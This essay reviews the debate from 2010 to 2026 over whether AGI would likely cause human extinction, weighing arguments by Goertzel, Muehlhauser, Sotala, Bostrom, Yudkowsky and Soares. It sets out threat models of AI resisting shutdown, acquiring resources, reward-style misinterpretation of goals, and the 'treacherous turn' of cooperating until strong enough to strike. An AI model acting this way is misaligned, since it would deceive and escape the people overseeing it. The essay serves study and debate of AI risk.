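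Kurzweil and others had already argued much of this case less formally. Goertzel found Chalmers's paper rather dull but valued its precision. As an example, he later cited its answer to critics who had complained that "intelligence" is too vague a word for anyone to predict that machines will have more and more of it. Chalmers showed that the vagueness doesn't matter as long as some of the important abilities that make up intelligence can keep growing. A reader who disagrees with such a paper can at least say which step is wrong. This was a modest standard, much lower than the one the commenters had set for Goertzel's machine.

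Muehlhauser, who had joined the Institute six months earlier, said he had "the same complaint" and wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written Chalmers's paper ten years before. Goertzel replied that his complaint went beyond presentation. He thought some of the Institute's main positions were almost certainly wrong, but when he tried to discuss them, people told him to study Less Wrong until he found the arguments implicit there. He suspected the Institute had no rigorous argument, or that its researchers sensed holes in it and avoided writing it down.

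Goertzel gave an example from 2010, when Anna Salamon of the Institute spoke to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would not be friendly. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she answered that the risk was still above zero and the stakes were high. Goertzel said he had had much the same conversation with Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Vassar and others. This is only his account, but the Less Wrong threads of 2010 show the same retreat from calling disaster likely to calling it possible.

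Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last. He said that the idea was a common view at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. This confirmed that Goertzel's 2010 complaint had been fair. Muehlhauser also planned to formalize the arguments and then write them up for "whatever I end up believing", which was honest wording because he might find that they supported a weaker conclusion.

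### What the Institute wrote in 2012

Muehlhauser offered a paper he had written with Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, as the Institute's latest account of its basic ideas. They made three main claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve themselves repeatedly.
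3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Goertzel agreed with most of Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper but said it did not even try to argue for the Scary Idea. The two argued for something close to the hard takeoff premise and claimed a good chance of it. But they wrote only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" be disastrous, which Goertzel called almost obvious. If a good chance means 60 per cent, and "could" covers anything from 1 to 99 per cent, the chance of disaster by this route is between 0.6 and 59 per cent. Muehlhauser accepted that the paper covered only the basics. He had written it as the opening chapter of a book about the intelligence explosion and wanted to get the basics right first.

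The two men identified one premise they disagreed about. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged. If so, a machine could be dangerous without any ill will towards people. Goertzel thought this would be true only if many separate AIs were competing for resources, which he did not expect. But even without competitors, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because that would make it less likely to achieve the goal.

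Less than three weeks later, Kaj Sotala posted a draft that came much closer to what Goertzel wanted. In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Sotala (2012) agreed that Goertzel had "a valid complaint". He dropped random minds altogether and considered the machine that Goertzel actually hoped to build, one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, whose builders would raise it with care. In outline, he argued:

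1. People will eventually lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour.
2. It is not enough for the AGI to understand what people want, because the understanding also has to guide its actions in the right way.
3. To achieve this, the builders must define their intentions and the concepts those intentions contain.
4. If the AGI's version of a concept differs from the human one, it may exploit the difference, probably with catastrophic results.
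5. Nobody can fully define common-sense concepts, and an AGI without human biases would probably learn them wrongly.
6. The builders could not check what it had learned, because its concepts would be hard to inspect.

Sotala concluded that there was "a very large chance" of creating an unfriendly mind. He argued for this mainly by developing the premise about fragile value, and he assumed the loss of control. The claim that a machine would exploit small differences needed the most support, since people's own concepts of happiness or fairness differ considerably, usually without catastrophe. Sotala needed to show why small differences would matter so much more in a very powerful machine. He also had to show how an unfriendly mind would lead to human extinction, though he thought that even a different concept of time might be enough to cause it.

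Kruel asked why a machine clever enough to be dangerous would fail to work out what its builders meant by "Make people happy". Sotala answered that a machine's programming is what makes it want anything, so the machine does not treat that programming as an instruction to interpret. He compared this to hunger. People who learn why hunger evolved still get hungry when eating does not serve that purpose. This answers Kruel well, but it does not show how often careful builders would get the programming wrong.

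Another commenter, speaking as a theoretical computer scientist, thought Sotala had taken an informal discussion and numbered the paragraphs to make it look deep, and wanted him to start by defining an AGI. Sotala meant to return to the draft, but said the Institute had so far preferred to pay him for other work. Muehlhauser had publicly agreed that the Institute needed an argument like this, so it is surprising that finishing one was not a higher priority.

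### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had meanwhile set out his own approach in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt, a collaborator on OpenCog. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that the worst outcomes were possible, doubted that anyone could guarantee against them, and sought instead to improve the odds. They recommended that builders give an AGI a stable hierarchy of goals, teach it ethics in stages as one would a child, and keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also suggested creating a community of mutually supportive AGIs and developing the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software.

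Their last recommendation was to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They feared that as technology improved, people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force. They did not think governments could prevent this, partly because nobody knew where to draw the line between ordinary AI and AGI. A dozen experts had recently held a workshop largely to devise tests for this kind of progress and had reached no firm conclusion.

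Goertzel and Pitt aimed for machines "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". If that means 80 per cent, one machine in five would not be Friendly. They wanted a Friendly AI to promote joy, growth and freedom, so a machine could fail to be Friendly without killing anybody. But if half of the failures caused human extinction, the risk of extinction would be 10 per cent. Builders could therefore reach the odds Goertzel and Pitt aimed for, and prove the Scary Idea wrong, while still running an enormous risk.

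Goertzel and Joel Pitt did not estimate how much any of the methods in "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" would help. They also admitted that their reasons for preferring open development to secrecy were qualitative and that they could not weigh the two rigorously. Goertzel had said the Singularity Institute was entitled to work on an intuition, and so was he. But by his own standard, the paper was a list of promising ideas, not an argument that OpenCog would probably be safe.

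### Bostrom's case

Two years later, Bostrom made a book-length case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel had named him in 2010 as a futurist who did not accept the Scary Idea. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and called it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, which had consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalism.

The main argument is in a chapter with the title "Is the default outcome doom?" Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog by John Danaher, reconstructs it from three theses. With the connecting steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

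1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition.
2. More or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that people can't rely on a superintelligence to be good just because it is clever.
3. Superintelligences with very different final goals would probably share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
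4. A superintelligence with a decisive advantage and no concern for people would therefore be likely to take the resources they need to survive.
5. So unless its builders manage to give it the right goals, the first superintelligence may well cause human extinction.

Bostrom argued for a rapid takeoff and replaced the premise about random minds with the orthogonality thesis. He supported the premise about fragile value with examples of machines that satisfy their instructions in terrible ways. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a smile, and if its builders forbade it to touch the facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. The Institute had described in 2010 the danger that an AI might cooperate only until it was strong enough to strike, and Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn".

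Readers disagreed about how likely Bostrom thought disaster was. An outline of the book in Quillette (2024) gives the default outcome as "(very likely) doom". In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the argument from the German university KIT, a superintelligence is "likely" to take control of the Earth's resources, which leads to extinction. Wilks (2017), in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, complained that Bostrom predicted the end of civilization "so confidently". Goertzel, who read the book closely, found no sentence in which Bostrom said that an AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He thought the answer to the question in the chapter's title was basically "maybe". This ambiguity was especially damaging because Goertzel had asked for an argument that extinction was likely.

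### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, thought that Bostrom had done for Yudkowsky's ideas what Chalmers had done for Kurzweil's. He said Bostrom presented the Scary Idea more rigorously than anyone at the Institute had, but with no stronger arguments. He reduced it to three steps:

1. Many possible minds would be much more powerful than humans and indifferent to them.
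2. The powerful AGIs that people actually build will not care about humans, and neither will the machines that those AGIs go on to produce.
3. An advanced AGI that does not care about humans will probably harm them.

Goertzel found it hard to deny that such minds were possible. He thought nobody could know what an indifferent AGI would do, since it might go somewhere people cannot detect and leave them alone. He put most weight on the step about the AGIs people actually create, which he wrote with "possible/highly probable" in brackets. He thought a defender could rationally argue for "possible" but needed to establish "highly probable".

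The orthogonality thesis cannot close this gap, because it concerns only what could happen in principle. Goertzel pointed out that something possible in principle can still be very unlikely. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken. Similarly, when Bostrom claimed that instrumental convergence holds for a "wide range" of goals and a "broad spectrum" of agents, Goertzel asked whether that meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent.

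These are fair objections to the two theses, but Bostrom's examples of misunderstood goals are reasons to expect failure even when builders try to succeed. Goertzel replied that the examples mainly threaten machines that maximize a fixed score, and that an AGI might absorb human values by living with people. He saw no reason to think a treacherous turn especially likely, and suggested studying AIs less intelligent than humans to find the conditions that produce one. This research would be useful, though a machine too weak to gain anything by turning on people might not show whether a stronger one would.

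Goertzel also agreed with the first four of six core beliefs that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. One of those four was that if people build a human-level AGI with friendly goals and let it modify itself freely, "the odds are high" that it will eventually stop pursuing those goals. He partly accepted that its new goals would probably have little in common with human values. He disagreed mainly with the last belief, that this would quite likely end the human race.

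This left Goertzel needing a reason to expect the new goals to be harmless. He argued that an AGI's development would depend on its upbringing and its dealings with people, so the result would not be random. But a non-random process can still end badly. He also argued that AGIs that did not care about preserving their own identity or goals might win a struggle among AGIs. If so, an AGI that insisted on remaining kind to people might lose to one that did not.

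Goertzel thought the odds that AGI would kill everyone were "not that high", and the odds that it would save people from terrorists armed with other advanced technologies were "pretty high". He acknowledged that these estimates were subjective, and said Bostrom's were too.

Others made the same objection to Yudkowsky. By March 2016 he had condensed his case into a short numbered argument, which concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem because AGI would not be "automatically nice". An economics blogger on Econlib (2016) answered that no group is automatically nice, including humanity. The blogger thought Yudkowsky needed the premise that AIs had a non-trivial chance of being dangerous. The blogger found this plausible, but only because many governments would build nasty AIs on purpose. Even with that premise, the argument would show only that the problem deserved attention.

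### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares claimed without hedging that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, everyone will die. Critics had told Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their work would destroy the world, which put them in much the same position as Goertzel in 2010. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complained that there was still "no standard argument to respond to", but thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book came closest to one. They also found that the book offered less evidence than its title had led them to expect.

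Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on how companies now make AI. Engineers do not write a neural network's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the network does well in training, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive. People later invented sweeteners with no calories. The two argue that a superintelligence would similarly want strange things only loosely related to its training, and could get them more easily without humans around. They add that its builders would have no chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

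This is an argument for the premise about lethal takeoff, and it doesn't depend on anyone picking a mind at random. It also depends less on a hard takeoff than the 2010 argument did, because AI only has to become powerful enough to defeat people, whether that takes days or years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore supplied the kind of argument Goertzel had asked for, with a conclusion even stronger than the Scary Idea.

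However, most of their case concerns trained neural networks, and OpenCog was not one. Let *G* stand for builders growing an AGI by training it in this way. With *A* and *E* as before,

P(*E* | *A*) ≥ P(*G* | *A*) × P(*E* | *A* and *G*)

If the book convinces someone that the last term is 90 per cent, and they are also 90 per cent sure that AGI will come from training of this kind, they should put the chance of extinction at 81 per cent or more. The Scary Idea would then be true even if every other method were perfectly safe. Someone in 2010 who gave such training only a 30 per cent chance of producing the first AGI would have put the chance of extinction at 27 per cent or more. The argument became far more important as neural networks took over the field, but it gives little reason to think that OpenCog would have been deadly. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the wider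 point that nobody understands AI well enough to make any design safe, which the Institute had already made in 2010.

Goertzel replied on 1 October 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, published in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*. He wrote that his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. He agreed that nobody could be certain AGI would not cause extinction, but saw no good argument for getting from that uncertainty to "everybody dies". He again dismissed the claim about random minds, and said people would create "mind children" whose values came from their own. This had been a good answer to Salamon in 2010, but Yudkowsky and Soares were now arguing that training would fail to pass on those values.

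Goertzel also accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out that they had said this only of superintelligence made with something like current technology. That condition matters to Goertzel because he does not believe that larger language models alone will lead to AGI. He is developing a different design, Hyperon, which he thinks is more likely to produce a machine with good values.

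Developers can influence how language models behave through training, and he took this as a hint that machines can learn values. It is at least evidence against the idea that human concepts are too complicated for a machine to learn. But Sotala had argued in 2012 that understanding what people want is not enough unless that understanding guides the machine's actions in the right way. Good behaviour in a fairly weak model also does not settle what a superintelligence would do.

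Goertzel also observed that mammals tend to be more compassionate than reptiles, and humans more broadly compassionate than most other mammals. He concluded that intelligence and values are closely connected in practice. His examples come from a small sample of related animals, many of which evolved to care for their young and live in groups. Goertzel and Pitt had reported in 2012 that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis drew the opposite lesson from the way people exploit less intelligent creatures.

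### The debate in 2026

In May 2026 Goertzel debated the subject with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and largely shares Yudkowsky's view. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira began by separating whether a superintelligent AI could kill everyone from whether it would. Goertzel readily agreed that it could, and added that a less intelligent one might too if someone connected it to the wrong weapons.

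They also largely agreed about takeoff. Goertzel expected human-level AGI by about 2029, a massive increase in its abilities within six to twelve months, and a machine far beyond people a year or two after that, though he said it could happen faster. In his 2010 post he had not known how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. He now thought the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence would be the most dangerous, because people would try to use the machines for their own ends.

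When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it and jokingly offered π per cent. He called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest", but Shapira got a more useful answer by dividing it into three claims:

- At least one possible AI combines extreme intelligence with terrible values.
- Such AIs are common among the possible ones.
- People will actually build one.

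Goertzel thought such an AI was probably possible, was unsure whether such AIs were common, and said the important question was whether people would build one. He had drawn the same distinction for Salamon sixteen years earlier.

He had also tried to work out mathematically whether an AGI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. He believed he had shown that a suitably designed superintelligence with compassionate goals would probably keep them, roughly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not show this for a machine only about as intelligent as a person, the stage that worried him most, because it would be less able to model itself. He also had not convinced himself that an AGI with bad goals would become kind.

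Goertzel's team had already seen small failures in OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can modify its own code. It sometimes disabled itself or badly misunderstood what a user wanted. The team then had it try each modification on a copy of itself first. Goertzel said the system was not intelligent enough to be dangerous. He expected to learn how to manage such problems by combining theory with practice, although he would have preferred to solve them by theory alone.

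Later that week, on the livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira replied that without mathematics for the early machines, their goals would "probably" settle on something bad. That doesn't follow, because the lack of a proof is compatible with either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of failure. He added that nobody has the tools to steer an AI towards the right goals, and that people who plan to fix problems as they arise are assuming they will always be able to stop the machine. These are better reasons for worry, but he still needed to explain why builders who tried hard would usually fail.

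Goertzel compared the task to bringing up children, and said his three adult children had turned out to be nice people. Shapira objected that it was hard to know how much of their compassion had been inborn. Goertzel accepted that children have a built-in capacity for compassion, and said designers would have to build something similar into an AGI before they could teach it. He thought this would be a major engineering achievement, but no harder than designing a laptop or a bridge. He also said the mainstream AI industry was not doing it. His optimism therefore applied to machines built the way he recommended, while the Scary Idea covers any AGI built without a provably safe design.
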